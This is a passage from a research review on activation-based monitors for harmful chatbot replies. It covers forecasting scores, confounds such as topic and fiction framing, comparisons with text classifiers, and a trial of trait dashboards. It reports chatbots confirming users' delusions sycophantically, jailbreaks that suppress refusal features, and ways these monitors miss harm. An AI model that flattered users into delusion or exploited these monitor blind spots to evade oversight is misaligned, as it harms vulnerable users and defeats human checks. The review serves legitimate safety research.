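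Readings from inside the model gave little warning. At turn 5, the best layers predicted whether a dialogue would fail with 71.4% accuracy, which corresponds to 10 of the 14 dialogues about contractions. The model broke the rule in nine of the 14, so predicting failure every time would have been almost as accurate.

The experiment took readings only every five turns, so a rise over three or four turns would have looked like a jump. Avoiding contractions is also an all-or-nothing rule, which a model breaks the first time it writes "don't", whereas a chatbot can confirm a delusion a little more each time. Sudden failures under one kind of instruction are a reason to test for sudden changes elsewhere, but they don't show that distressed users' conversations follow the same pattern.

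### Forecasting harm within a reply

A reading can also move while a model is writing a single reply. *TrajGuard* (2026) found that a model's readings at the end of a jailbreak prompt often overlapped with those for harmless prompts, but drifted towards a harmful region as the model wrote its answer. A monitor that read only the last token of the prompt would miss some of these cases, even if it tracked that reading across turns.

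A reading can also change across the layers of a model. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) started with the final reading for a prompt, then added features of the reading's curve across layers: its average, its total rise, how steadily it rose, how sharply it bent and the layer at which the harm signal began. Each addition improved detection. Adding the layer where the signal began helped most, raising F1 by 1.3 points out of 100 on one set of adversarial prompts. The shape of a curve can thus contain information that its final value lacks, but this curve describes how the model processes one prompt, not how a conversation develops.

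*AERIC* (2026) combines several signals to forecast harm a few words before the model writes it. At each token of a reply, it calculates three scores from the activation:

```
g_t = f_t − α c_t + β r_t           f = future hazard, c = support, r = drift
m_t = 0.3 g_t + 0.7 m_{t−1}         alarm when m_t reaches the threshold
```

The future hazard score is trained to recognise the tokens just before harmful text begins, whereas most detectors are trained to recognise text that is already harmful. If the harmful part of a training reply begins at token 40, tokens 24 to 40 are labelled 1 and the others 0. A high score means harm is likely to begin within the next 16 tokens, or roughly a dozen words.

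**Support.** This score is high for safe, supportive or calming text and low for text that is harmful or about to become so. Subtracting it makes a caring reply less likely to cause an alarm. Take the woman from an earlier section who was grieving for her father, and suppose that two possible replies to her both have a hazard score of 1.2 because they discuss despair. With invented values and weights of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the totals are far apart:

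```
                     f       c       r       g
caring reply        1.2     1.5     0.2    −0.2
harmful reply       1.2    −0.8     1.0     2.5
```

The third score, drift, measures how the current activation differs from a summary of the prompt. The researchers trained it on pairs of safe and unsafe replies to the same prompt, so it should respond to the direction the reply has taken rather than to the subject. It measures change from a fixed starting point, much like Das and Fioretto's total, and doesn't track readings from one user message to the next.

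The final step smooths the score so that one unusual token has limited influence. If g jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, m rises to 0.30, 0.51 and then 0.66 over the next three tokens.

The researchers tested the scores on two sets of labelled replies. One was DiaSafety, which Park and colleagues also used for GAUGE, and the other was Harmful Advice, where bad advice can sound reasonable. They used activations from Qwen3 8B and added one score at a time:

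| Scores included | AUROC on DiaSafety | AUROC on Harmful Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Future hazard | 0.684 | 0.687 |
| Future hazard and support | 0.699 | 0.843 |
| Future hazard, support and drift | 0.714 | 0.858 |

Support made by far the largest difference, adding 0.156 on Harmful Advice. This is good evidence that a monitor should learn what helpful replies look like as well as harmful ones. Drift added only 0.015 on each set. The 95% confidence interval for the full monitor on DiaSafety runs from 0.684 to 0.743, so this gain could be due to chance. The researchers also didn't test support or drift alone, and drift might have added more if they had included it before support.

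These AUROCs come from the smoothed score at the end of a complete reply, so they measure how well the monitor classifies replies, not how early it warns. To test early warning, the researchers used collections of harmful requests and told the model to answer without refusing. They set the threshold so that at most 10% of safe replies in separate data would cause an alarm. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the monitor raised an alarm within 64 tokens for 64.4% of Qwen's replies, and within the first eight tokens for 57.5%. The monitor may therefore have been responding mostly to the request rather than to how the reply developed. Because these collections contain no harmless requests, the test also can't show how often the monitor would stop a good answer.

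AERIC could stop a reply partway through, and it slowed generation by only 2.3%. But it forecasts only 16 tokens ahead, so it can't predict at turn 5 that the reply at turn 6 will be harmful. To find out whether its scores rise over a conversation, researchers could record the highest smoothed score in each reply and calculate the level and slope of that series.

### What a fair test would need

Researchers can base much of a fair test across turns on a method for evaluating failures within a single reply. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, studied replies in which a model gets stuck repeating itself. They marked the token where each loop began, then set each monitor's threshold on separate data so that at most 5% of normal replies would cause an alarm. They then checked whether the first alarm came before or after the loop began.

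Most of the differences did not show up in AUROC. One type of probe had an AUROC above 0.96 at every layer of Apertus 8B, but it flagged seven times as many of the 256 tokens before the loop at the best layer as at the worst. A rule that only checked whether a reply had reached its maximum length also had a nearly perfect AUROC, because every loop ran to the limit, but it could never give an early warning. An early warning in one model also doesn't guarantee one in another, since the probes fired before most loops in Apertus and Llama 3.1 8B but usually after the loop had begun in Mistral 7B.

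Researchers would mark the first harmful reply in each conversation and discard everything after it, because risky replies tend to recur and a monitor that saw the first one could easily predict the next. The judge or clinician who marks the reply should read the whole conversation. Researchers should also fix the threshold, the layer and the number of turns used to calculate the slope before testing, and test on conversations from new users.

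Every reading should come from before the reply it is meant to predict, so a reading averaged over one reply can only be used to predict later replies. If the monitors being compared take readings at different points in the conversation, it is also unclear whether a difference in their accuracy comes from using the trend or from reading earlier.

The test has to control for turn number. Harmful replies may be more common late in a conversation, activations can change with length alone, and Husieva and Alvarez's harmfulness readings worked better in later turns. A rising reading could therefore predict harm only because it tracks the length of the conversation. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) avoids part of this problem by pairing each harmful conversation with a harmless one that also has eight user messages, so researchers can compare readings at the same turn.

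A text-only monitor used for comparison should receive the full conversation so far, including the model's earlier replies. Hu and colleagues found that detection became significantly worse when they replaced the part of their text classifier that relates turns to each other with a simple average, so relationships between turns are visible in text too. *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (2026) describes a text-only system that predicts when a conversation will first become unsafe, and reports that it anticipated 88.3% of violations. A monitor that reads activations should have to outperform a system like this at the same false-alarm rate.

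With those controls in place, researchers could fit three models to the same training conversations and compare their predictions on new ones:

```
1.  turn number + text score
2.  turn number + text score + level
3.  turn number + text score + level + slope
```

If the second model predicts better than the first, the activations add information beyond the text, and if the third predicts better than the second, the trend adds information beyond the level. Another version of the third model could use the running sum instead of the slope. A simpler check would compare turns with the same level but different histories, such as readings of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in one conversation and four readings of 0.4 in another. If harmful replies follow both histories equally often, the rise has no predictive value.

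Researchers should report the lead for each conversation, the share of harmful replies without any alarm, and the share of harmless conversations with one. An average lead can hide failures. Four conversations with leads of 0, 0, 0 and 8 turns have an average lead of 2, though three of them had no advance warning. Researchers should also compare the monitor with random alarms, as De Negri and colleagues did. If a 12-turn conversation has its first harmful reply at turn 10, an alarm at a random turn has a 75% chance of coming at least one turn before it. They should also count false alarms per conversation, because a monitor with a 1% chance of a false alarm at each turn would flag about 39% of harmless 50-turn conversations if the errors were independent.

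Finding suitable conversations is harder than running the analysis. Researchers could pass the logs of people who reported harm through an open-weight model and take readings at each turn, but GPT-4o wrote most of the replies in those logs, so this would test whether one model's activations predict another model's replies. To predict a model's own replies, researchers would need that model to take part in the conversation, most likely with a simulated user. Using both kinds of data would help, because a trend that predicted harm only with simulated users might result from how their instructions make them escalate.

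## How to check that a reading measures what its label says

A reading can predict harmful replies and still have the wrong label. If a "sycophancy" direction tracks how informal a conversation is, it may work on one set of conversations and fail on another, and a reviewer who sees it rise will draw the wrong conclusion. Researchers can check a label in several ways, but the easiest checks provide the weakest evidence.

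### Asking for a trait at ten levels

Karny and colleagues used graded system prompts to choose a layer, and the same prompts are their main evidence that their six scores measure the traits they are named after. For every trait, Llama 3.1 8B's scores rose almost linearly with the requested level (R² of at least 0.90). Three people also rated a sample of the prompts, and their ratings differed from the intended level by 0.99 points on average.

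This rules out a direction that has nothing to do with the trait. It doesn't show that the score tracks Llama's behaviour, because the three people rated the prompts and nobody rated the replies. If a prompt asked for toxicity at level 9 and Llama answered politely, the score could still be high, because the instruction to be toxic is part of the text Llama has processed.

In Karny and colleagues' later trial with human users, one participant asked for advice on making friends, found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic", and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. The empathy score was negative on every turn and averaged −0.38. The researchers treat the mismatch as the participant's mistake, but the score could equally be wrong. Zero also has no fixed meaning on their scale, so a negative score doesn't have to mean a cold reply. Independent ratings of the replies would help settle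 whether the score was wrong.

### Sending messages meant to move a score

Graded prompts cover the whole range of a trait, while an ordinary message may change it only slightly. Karny and colleagues' other test is therefore closer to real monitoring. It measured how far messages meant to bring out a trait or its opposite moved the score. They ran it ten times in simulated 12-turn conversations, with new messages in a random order each time. They used both an ordinary assistant prompt and a prompt for a bold character willing to play any role.

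| Messages aimed at | Score measured | Change, assistant prompt | Change, role-play prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | Empathy | +0.66 | +0.69 |
| Romance | Romance | +0.37 | +0.29 |
| Toxicity | Toxicity | +0.24 | +0.26 |
| Sycophancy | Sycophancy | +0.06 | +0.14 |
| Honesty | Sycophancy | −0.23 | −0.14 |

Of the six traits, sycophancy is the closest to confirming a delusion, but messages meant to raise it barely changed its score. When the chatbot told the man with the humming wall that he knew what he had heard, it both comforted him and agreed with him. If the scores behaved as they did in this test, empathy could rise about eleven times as much as sycophancy, and a reviewer would see a chatbot becoming kinder. To catch the agreement, a monitor would need such a low threshold for sycophancy that small random changes might trigger an alert.

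The sycophancy score fell after messages aimed at honesty, so it can change. Researchers could have people rate Llama's replies to find out whether the score missed a real change in behaviour. The test should include delusional conversations, because agreeing that a neighbour is hostile may look different inside the model from praising a bad essay.

The large change in empathy also needs careful interpretation. Karny and colleagues take the score at the end of the user's message, and a message written to bring out empathy is probably a sad one. A direction that responded only to sadness in the user's text would therefore pass this test. A better test would send the same sad message to a model instructed to answer coldly. If the score measures empathy, it should then be much lower.

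### Changing the activations

Steering provides stronger evidence, because it tests whether a direction affects what the model does. Lu and colleagues tried this with the Assistant Axis. They used 1,100 pairings of a harmful question with a system prompt that cast the model as a character likely to answer it. Their three models gave harmful replies 65.3 to 88.5% of the time with these system prompts and 0.5 to 4.5% of the time without them.

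Steering the models towards the assistant end significantly reduced harmful replies. The models usually still answered, but with harmless suggestions. For example, Llama recommended vandalism when playing an eco-extremist, but with steering it recommended organised boycotts instead. The researchers also tested a gentler method that changes the activations only when the reading falls below a set minimum. In Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

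These results show that the axis influences harmful behaviour, but not that a monitor using it would give a warning. Steering forces the reading to change. In a real conversation, a model might confirm a delusion while its reading stays in the normal range, so the monitor would show nothing unusual even if steering could improve the reply.

The effect was also uneven, as steering away from the assistant end raised the rate of harmful replies only slightly. This fits the earlier finding that a model far from its usual character may be playing an angel or a demon. A reading can also be useful without controlling anything, just as a barometer helps forecast storms even though moving its needle won't cause one.

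### Harmful replies and warnings about harm

A reading for dangerous content should distinguish a reply that provides it from one that warns against it. When asked about the neighbour's door, two chatbots might both discuss breaking in, but one might explain how to open the lock while the other says that breaking in is a crime and could get someone hurt.

*Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025) tested a similar distinction with computer code. The study used a sparse autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B to compare insecure code without comment, insecure code with a warning not to use it, and secure code. A feature associated with running code activated at 150 to 180 on insecure code, with or without the warning, and below 20 on secure code. A probe trained only on code without warnings also classified code with the warning as insecure, with complete confidence.

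The result is less damaging than it sounds, because the warned text still contained the insecure code, and a feature that detects such code should be active with or without the warning. A fairer test would include warnings that describe the flaw without showing the code. The study has a single author, used models of at most 3 billion parameters, and covers only code. Still, chatbots often repeat a dangerous idea to argue against it, and a monitor could wrongly flag that as approval.

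Enkhbayar also found that a probe sometimes scored secure code above insecure code. Its confidence was 0.99 for secure code that began immediately and about 0.10 for insecure code that followed a friendly introduction, so it may have been responding to how a reply opened. In another test, he switched off four features associated with insecure code while the model was writing. The rate of insecure code stayed at 88%, so a feature can track a behaviour without controlling it.

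### Two requests on the same topic

Topic can mislead a monitor even more than a warning can. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) used 100 harmful and 100 ordinary requests to compute a difference-of-means direction for each of five open-weight models. He then tested the directions on 70 pairs of requests that shared a topic and similar wording but asked for different things, such as spreading malware and analysing it. Language models wrote the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed them by hand.

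AUROC was 0.996 to 0.999 on broad collections of harmful and harmless requests, but fell to between 0.701 and 0.860 on the pairs. The thresholds from the broad data still caught 94 to 100% of the harmful requests in the pairs, but they also flagged 69 to 99% of the harmless ones, including 69 out of 70 for Llama 3.1 8B. The same thresholds flagged at most 1.2% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a standard test of false alarms, so a researcher who used only XSTest would have thought the monitor was safe to use.

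The harmful request usually scored higher than its partner, in 83 to 93% of pairs. An invented example shows why that isn't enough:

```
              harmful request    harmless request
pair 1               9                  7
pair 2               6                  4
```

Each harmful request scores above its harmless partner, but a threshold low enough to catch the harmful request that scored 6 also flags the harmless one that scored 7. Schwarz tried three other kinds of probe trained on the same broad data. They flagged at most 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20 to 67% of the harmful ones. Probes trained directly on matched pairs did far better, with an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995, so the activations contained the distinction, but the earlier probes hadn't learned it from the broad data. A delusion monitor would need the same kind of training, for example on pairs of replies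 about surveillance where one confirms the user's belief and the other questions it.

### Harmfulness or the decision to refuse

A reading labelled "harmfulness" may instead measure whether the model is about to refuse. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) separated the two by comparing models. They examined Latent Guard, a monitor that Zhao, Huang and colleagues built from the harmfulness signal they had found at the end of the user's message (position A). Latent Guard scores a prompt by whether its activations are closer to those of harmful or harmless examples.

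For any two models, the researchers took only the prompts that one refused and the other answered. They calculated how well each model's reading picked out the prompts that the model itself had refused, as an AUROC, then added the two results and subtracted 1:

```
readings depend only on the prompt:       0.7 + 0.3 − 1 = 0
each reading follows its own model:       0.7 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.4
```

In the first case, both models rank the prompts in the same order. Exactly one of the two models refused each prompt, so an AUROC of 0.7 for one means 0.3 for the other. Over 78 pairs of models, the typical result for Latent Guard was 0.04 at position A and 0.23 at position B, just before the reply. For comparison, the model's own probability of starting with a refusal gave 0.45.

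The reading at position A mostly reflects the request, while the reading at position B partly reflects the model's own decision. This difference matters for a monitor meant to catch mistakes. If a model is entirely willing to confirm a delusion, a reading that tracks its willingness to refuse will be low when an alarm is needed.

### Features that have gone silent

A low reading can also hide something important. On any one prompt, about 99% of a model's features are inactive, and most interpretability tools ignore them. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, argue that some of these features would be active if others weren't holding them down, and that a model may depend on them to refuse a harmful request. Here is a simplified version with invented numbers:

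```
                                push from text   suppression   activation
harmful request                       5               1             4
same request, as fiction              5               6             0
harmless request                      0               0             0
```

The second and third requests give the same reading for very different reasons.

Swain and Dutta used transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders, to study features linked to refusal in five open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. When an automated attack reworded a request until the model complied, the activation of some of these features fell by as much as 80%, while the suppression acting on them rose. The researchers then increased the suppression without changing the prompt. At the strongest setting, 29% of refusals turned into harmful replies, compared with 5% after the same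 change to random features. Any steering test should include a comparison like this, since disturbing a model at random can also change its behaviour.

A monitor that already tracked a suppressed feature would detect the drop in its activity, but couldn't tell suppression from a change of subject. A chart of the most active features wouldn't show the drop. The study covers refusals of harmful requests, so nobody knows whether similar suppression happens when a model goes along with a delusion. A monitor could still check for features that should be active but aren't. For example, if a user writes about suicide and a feature for offering help stays inactive, that could justify a closer look even when no feature for harm is active.

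### Other things that can move a reading

Researchers should also try to rule out ordinary features of a conversation that could move a reading without any change in harm.

| Confound | How it can mislead | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | A discussion of poison gives a high reading even if the user teaches chemistry | Pair harmful and harmless messages on one topic, as Schwarz did |
| Length | Activations tend to grow as the text gets longer | Compare with harmless conversations of the same length |
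| Turn number | Late messages may score high only because they come late | Send the same messages in random order, as Karny and colleagues did |
| Fiction | A novelist's character can sound like a person in danger | Put the same fictional frame around harmful and harmless messages |
| Quotation | A chatbot repeats a delusion in order to question it | Present one sentence as a claim, as a quotation and as a denial |

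Researchers can put prepared messages in random order, but a real person's story stops making sense when rearranged. For real conversations, they can instead compare harmful and harmless ones at the same turn. They also need to check the wording, since Husieva and Alvarez suggest that their readings may have worked better in late turns because attackers had become more explicit.

The control for fiction can be hard to pass. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar ran a similar test on 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests wrapped in the same kinds of jailbreak framing. They added the share of harmful requests that Latent Guard missed to the share of harmless ones it flagged. Guessing would give a total of 1. Latent Guard's total was between 0.78 and 0.96, depending on the model, compared with 0.50 for Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier that reads only text.

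### Competing with a monitor that reads only the text

The most demanding check for a monitor is whether its readings add anything to what a classifier can learn from the text alone. High scores on standard test sets aren't enough to establish this. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) trained small probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and reached an F1 of 83 to 99% on three collections of labelled text. But when Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar tested monitors on prompts similar to their training data, activation monitors had an AUROC of at least 0.998, and a simple classifier based on word counts reached 0.96 to 0.98. When word counts alone score that high, there is almost no room for activations to do better.

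They therefore collected 2,248 requests with misleading wording. Some harmful requests used slang or technical terms, or came with a persuasive argument. Some harmless ones had a word or two changed to sound violent or criminal. The researchers trained activation probes and text classifiers on the same 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless examples, and tested them with 15 open-weight models. To compare the monitors fairly, they set each one to flag the same share of harmless requests as the model itself refused, typically 4.5%.

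| Monitor | Reads | AUROC | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | Activations at A | 0.65 | 24.1% |
| Linear probe | Activations at A | 0.809 | 31.5% |
| Small neural network | Activations at A | 0.809 | 36.0% |
| Word counts | Text | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Text embedding, linear classifier | Text | 0.794 | 32.7% |
| Text embedding, small neural network | Text | 0.811 | 34.9% |
| Llama Guard 3, without this training | Text | 0.811 | 39.5% |

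The models' own refusals caught 32.1%. On these prompts, a probe on activations did about as well as the same kind of classifier on a text embedding, and Llama Guard 3 caught more than either.

Latent Guard caught 44% when it took its reading at position B, more than any monitor in the table. But at that position the reading follows the model's own decision, and part of the gain came from how the researchers counted refusals. They searched replies for a list of standard phrases, which missed refusals worded differently. Of 135 replies to harmful requests that this search counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help.

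On harmful requests with a persuasive argument, the linear probe on activations clearly outperformed the linear classifier on text embeddings. Its AUROC was 0.11 higher, and it was ahead in all 15 models. This could matter when users give long, sympathetic reasons for a dangerous request. Activation probes also did much better on harmless requests with alarming words. But at the threshold that worked best for those requests, the linear probe flagged 59% of harmless requests with jailbreak framing, while the models refused only 4% of them.

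Schwarz's results are somewhat more favorable to activations. Classifiers based on word and character patterns, trained on the same broad data, fell to an AUROC of 0.535 to 0.567 on the same-topic pairs, well below the activation readings. Training on matched pairs raised the text-based classifiers to 0.908 to 0.955, still below the activation probes. In a separate analysis, however, adding activation-based predictions to text-based ones brought no measurable gain.

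All of these comparisons used single requests, so they can't show whether activations help more when the danger depends on earlier messages. The multi-turn comparisons described earlier mostly set activation monitors against text filters that judged each turn separately or weren't trained for the task. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) gives a more suitable text baseline. It tested Llama Guard on conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful replies, giving it the whole conversation so far at each turn. The monitor kept false alarms within the researchers' limit. How much harm it caught depended strongly on whether its text classifier was trained to judge unfinished text, which Llama Guard was not.

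An activation monitor could therefore outperform Llama Guard on conversations just because Llama Guard performs poorly on them. A text classifier trained on the same conversations would be a fairer comparison, but no published study seems to have made it for conversations involving distress or delusion.

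## Showing the readings to people, and a randomised trial of doing so

Most of the readings described so far appear in papers, on charts that researchers drew after the conversation ended. A few teams have shown readings on screen during a conversation, to other researchers or to ordinary users. The design of the display affects what a viewer can learn, and a poor design can make a harmless conversation look dangerous.

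### What each display suits

The most detailed display colours every token by its reading, as Sofroniew and colleagues' transcript viewer does. If a long reply is harmless apart from one sentence that confirms a delusion, the colours can help a reviewer find that sentence. They are much less useful for a fifty-turn conversation, where a reviewer would have to compare thousands of coloured tokens to see whether the replies were slowly getting worse.

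A line graph with one point per turn is better for following a whole conversation. Lu and colleagues average the Assistant Axis reading over the tokens in each turn, so a reader can see roughly when Llama began to drift in the conversation that ended with suicidal thoughts. The graph doesn't show which words changed the reading, so a reviewer still needs the transcript alongside it.

A feature dashboard is a page about one SAE feature, usually with its label and the texts that activate it most. Neuronpedia has dashboards for more than 64 million features in ten Gemma 3 models (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026, *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*). A reviewer who sees an unfamiliar feature's activation rise can look up what the feature responds to, but the dashboard shows nothing about the conversation under review. The reviewer would need an attribution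 graph to trace how features in one turn affected those in another.

Neuronpedia also hosts Anthropic's demonstration of the Assistant Axis, where visitors chat side by side with the public version of Llama 3.3 70B and a capped version, which is kept near the assistant end of the axis as in the replays described earlier. A scale from "Role-Play" to "Assistant" displays the readings. Visitors can open prepared conversations about isolation, sycophancy and tax fraud, or start their own. This format is good for showing what drift changes, because visitors can compare the drifted reply with the capped model's. Chanin and colleagues also invite visitors to try to make the capped model misbehave, and say that it isn't unbreakable.

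### How a flat series can look alarming

Suppose a sycophancy reading over six turns is 0.12, 0.08, 0.10, 0.13, 0.09 and 0.12. It wobbles a little and ends where it began. A designer who wants a cleaner line might replace each reading with the average of the last three, then let the software fit the vertical axis to the result:

| Turn | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
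| Average of the last three | 0.100 | 0.103 | 0.107 | 0.113 |
| Height on an axis from 0 to 1 | 10% | 10% | 11% | 11% |
| Height on an axis from 0.100 to 0.115 | 0% | 22% | 44% | 89% |

On the narrow axis, the line climbs from the bottom of the chart almost to the top. Smoothing adds to the illusion. Neighbouring averages share two of their three readings, so random variation turns into slow waves, which the narrow axis then magnifies.

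Choosing which trait to show can mislead in the same way. Four readings that contain only noise will be in rising order one time in 24, or about 4%. If a display tracks six independent traits, the chance that at least one rises at every step is about 23%, and with 50 traits it is about 88%. Real traits tend to move together, so the exact figures would differ. Still, a display that picks out the trait with the steepest rise will often find one in a harmless conversation, and an SAE has thousands of features to pick from.

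A wide axis can cause the opposite problem. If toxicity almost never exceeds 0.02 in ordinary conversations, a rise to 0.10 could be important but hardly visible on an axis from 0 to 1. Designers can reduce both errors by shading the range of readings from harmless conversations at the same turn. They can also keep the axis fixed, plot the raw readings behind any smoothed line, and choose the traits in advance.

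### TalkTuner

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced TalkTuner, an early attempt to show users internal readings of what a model had inferred about them. It ran on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. After the user's message, the system added an unfinished sentence such as "I think the gender of this user is" and applied probes to the activation at the last token of that sentence. A panel beside the chat showed the model's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a confidence percentage. Users could also steer the model by pinning an estimate to a different value, and see how its answer changed.

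Nineteen people, mostly students and researchers, used TalkTuner to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. After six turns, its estimates of their age, gender and education matched what they had reported 78% of the time. Across all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women.

One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the panel showed that the model had identified him as a woman. The reading was wrong about him but explained the model's replies. Similarly, a low distress reading for a desperate user might explain why the chatbot responds so casually.

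The controls also exposed biases. When one participant moved the socioeconomic status control towards low, the model shortened a requested ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days. A woman found that she got better answers after setting her gender to male, which made her trust the chatbot less. Ten participants linked their trust to whether the model's estimates about them were correct. Five said that seeing the estimates was uncomfortable, and this discomfort would matter even more if a display showed users how distressed or delusional they seemed.

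### From one snapshot to a display that follows the conversation

In the *Neural Transparency* study, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn at MIT showed users readings about the chatbot itself. Eighty people each wrote a system prompt for an emotional support chatbot, and 42 of them saw a sunburst chart of how strongly their prompt activated traits such as empathy and sycophancy. The chart didn't change during the chat that followed.

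Those 42 rated the chart as very helpful, but it had little measurable effect. They revised their prompts about as often as the control group, ended up with chatbots that had similar trait scores, and felt no better able to predict unintended behaviour. They reported more trust in the chatbot afterwards, 5.60 out of 7 compared with 5.13 in the control group (d = 0.46, the difference in standard deviations). But the change in trust over the chat didn't differ between the groups, so this is weak evidence that the chart raised trust. If it did, that would be a concern, because people would trust the chatbot more without understanding it better. Karny and colleagues suggested that unintended behaviour may take longer conversations to appear.

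Their next interface therefore updates after every user message, and it keeps the sunburst to show the chatbot's current state. The inner ring groups traits into desirable (green), potentially harmful (red) and neutral (grey). "Empathetic" is green, even though a chatbot can be warm while it confirms a delusion. In the outer ring, each trait's wedge grows with its score, and opposite traits such as "toxic" and "respectful" mirror each other. The researchers preferred this to a bar chart because the top bar tends to draw the most attention, and because the sunburst's outline gives an overall impression of the chatbot's personality.

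Below the sunburst, a drift panel shows the history of one trait. Each turn adds a dot between the trait's two opposite ends, as in this invented example:

```
          unempathetic        0        empathetic
turn 1                        |     o
turn 2                        |         o
turn 3                        |   o
turn 4              o         |
```

At turn 4, the sunburst would show a wedge for "unempathetic" but not that the chatbot had been empathetic a turn earlier. The drift panel shows the reversal, but it would be hard to work out the chatbot's current behaviour from six such histories at once. Karny and colleagues concluded that no single chart could show both current behaviour and its history well, so they linked the two charts. Clicking a wedge brings up that trait's history, and clicking an earlier dot restores the sunburst from that turn and scrolls the chat to the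 corresponding message.

A message can change several traits at once, so the interface also highlights the one that changed most since the previous turn. The drift panel switches to that trait, a note such as "Behavioral Swing: Empathetic" appears under the user's message, and the message, dot and wedge pulse gently.

The rule sets no minimum change, so a cue appears even if the largest change is tiny. It can also miss gradual drift. If sycophancy rises by 0.05 per turn for ten turns while empathy swings up and down by 0.2, sycophancy will have risen by 0.5 without getting a cue. This could easily happen, since empathy responded far more strongly to messages than sycophancy did in the researchers' own tests. The researchers acknowledge that the cues compare only the latest two turns, and suggest describing changes over the whole conversation.

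### The trial

Karny and colleagues tested the interface with 246 adults in the United States, recruited online. Participants chatted with Llama 3.1 8B in two ten-minute sessions. Nobody saw readings in the first session. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned 81 people to see no readings, 85 to see a static sunburst based on the system prompt, and 80 to use the full dynamic interface.

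Each participant talked to an ordinary assistant in one session and the role-playing character from the researchers' earlier tests in the other. Before chatting, they read the system prompt and predicted how the chatbot would rate on six traits, using scales from −10 to +10. They could chat about anything they liked but were told to watch for changes in the chatbot's personality. Afterwards, they rated the same traits again.

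The researchers rescaled the ratings to run from −1 to 1, like the trait scores, and calculated the typical gap between the two:

```
error = √( Σ (rating − score)² / 6 )        summed over the six traits
```

If someone is off by 0.5 on every trait, the error is 0.5. Because the formula squares the gaps, being off by 1.2 on one trait and right on the other five gives almost the same error, 0.49. For the main outcome, each trait's score is its average over all turns of the conversation.

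Without readings, in the first session, typical errors were 0.6 to 0.7. In the second session, both comparisons on the main outcome favoured the richer display. A negative d means a smaller error:

| Rating, and the score it was compared with | Either display against none | Dynamic against static |
|---|---|---|
| Before the chat, score for the system prompt | d = −0.49 | same chart for both |
| After the chat, score for the system prompt | d = −0.34 | not significant |
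| After the chat, score at the last turn | d = −0.35 | not significant |
| After the chat, average score (main outcome) | d = −0.36 | d = −0.32 |

These effects are modest. If errors follow a bell curve, a d of −0.36 means that a random person with a display has about a 60% chance of a smaller error than a random person without one, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The displays mainly helped people talking to the role-playing character, whose scores moved more.

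The advantage of the dynamic display over the static one is less certain, with a p-value of 0.037, and it appeared in only one of the three comparisons after the chat. Karny and colleagues argue that the average is the natural target because the question asked about the whole conversation. But they didn't preregister the trial, so there is no public record that they chose this outcome before seeing the results. The abstract of an earlier version, *Multi-Turn Neural Transparency* (2026), reports effects of having a display ranging from −0.34 to −0.49, while the latest version leads with −0.36. The trial also tested the sunburst, drift panel and cues together, so it can't show which of them helped.

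Among people without a display, confidence that they could predict the chatbot's behaviour rose by 0.41 points on a 7-point scale, and trust in the chatbot rose by 0.27 points. Neither confidence nor trust rose significantly in the groups with displays. The researchers interpret this as suggesting that displays temper overconfidence. However, a significant change in one group but not in another doesn't establish that the groups differ. Comparing the changes directly would provide stronger evidence.

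### The display supplied the answer key

The trial scored participants against the same numbers that the dynamic display had just shown them, so a participant could score well by copying a wrong reading. Suppose a chatbot confirms a user's delusion, but the sycophancy score wrongly stays at −0.5, on the "honest" side. One participant trusts the display and rates sycophancy at −0.5. Another ignores it, reads the replies and rates sycophancy at +0.8. The trial would record a gap of 0 for the first and 1.3 for the second, although only the second noticed the sycophancy.

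Karny and colleagues reply that participants couldn't copy the answer, because they had to judge the whole conversation and the sunburst shows one turn at a time. The results give this some support. If people had copied the final sunburst, the dynamic display should have had a clear advantage when the researchers compared ratings with the last score, and it didn't. But the drift panel shows every earlier score for a trait, so a user could estimate the average by eye. Even careful judgements based on the display would show only that people had learned the instrument's readings.

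The four participants the researchers describe in detail illustrate the problem. One of the most accurate wrote that they watched the display swing with each new question and noted which questions moved it most. One of the least accurate had looked at the display but preferred to judge the replies. This was the person from the previous section whose high empathy rating clashed with a negative score. The first participant does better on the error measure even if the second understood the chatbot better.

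A third participant, who had the static display, provides some evidence in favour of the scores. The chart showed mild empathy, but this participant found the chatbot robotic and uncaring, and rated its empathy at −0.7. Unseen by the participant, the score had fallen to about −0.5 for most of the conversation, which agreed with their impression of the replies. The fourth participant relied on the same kind of static chart and rated the chatbot as mildly sycophantic, long after its score had moved to the honest side.

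The same question affects the finding that people judge chatbots badly without help. In the first session, participants' ratings were further from the scores after the chat than before it. Karny and colleagues conclude that reading the replies didn't help people understand the model. But people may have judged the replies reasonably well while the scores measured something else. Researchers could test this by having independent raters score the replies without seeing the display, then measuring participants' errors against those ratings.

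### Do people act differently when they know?

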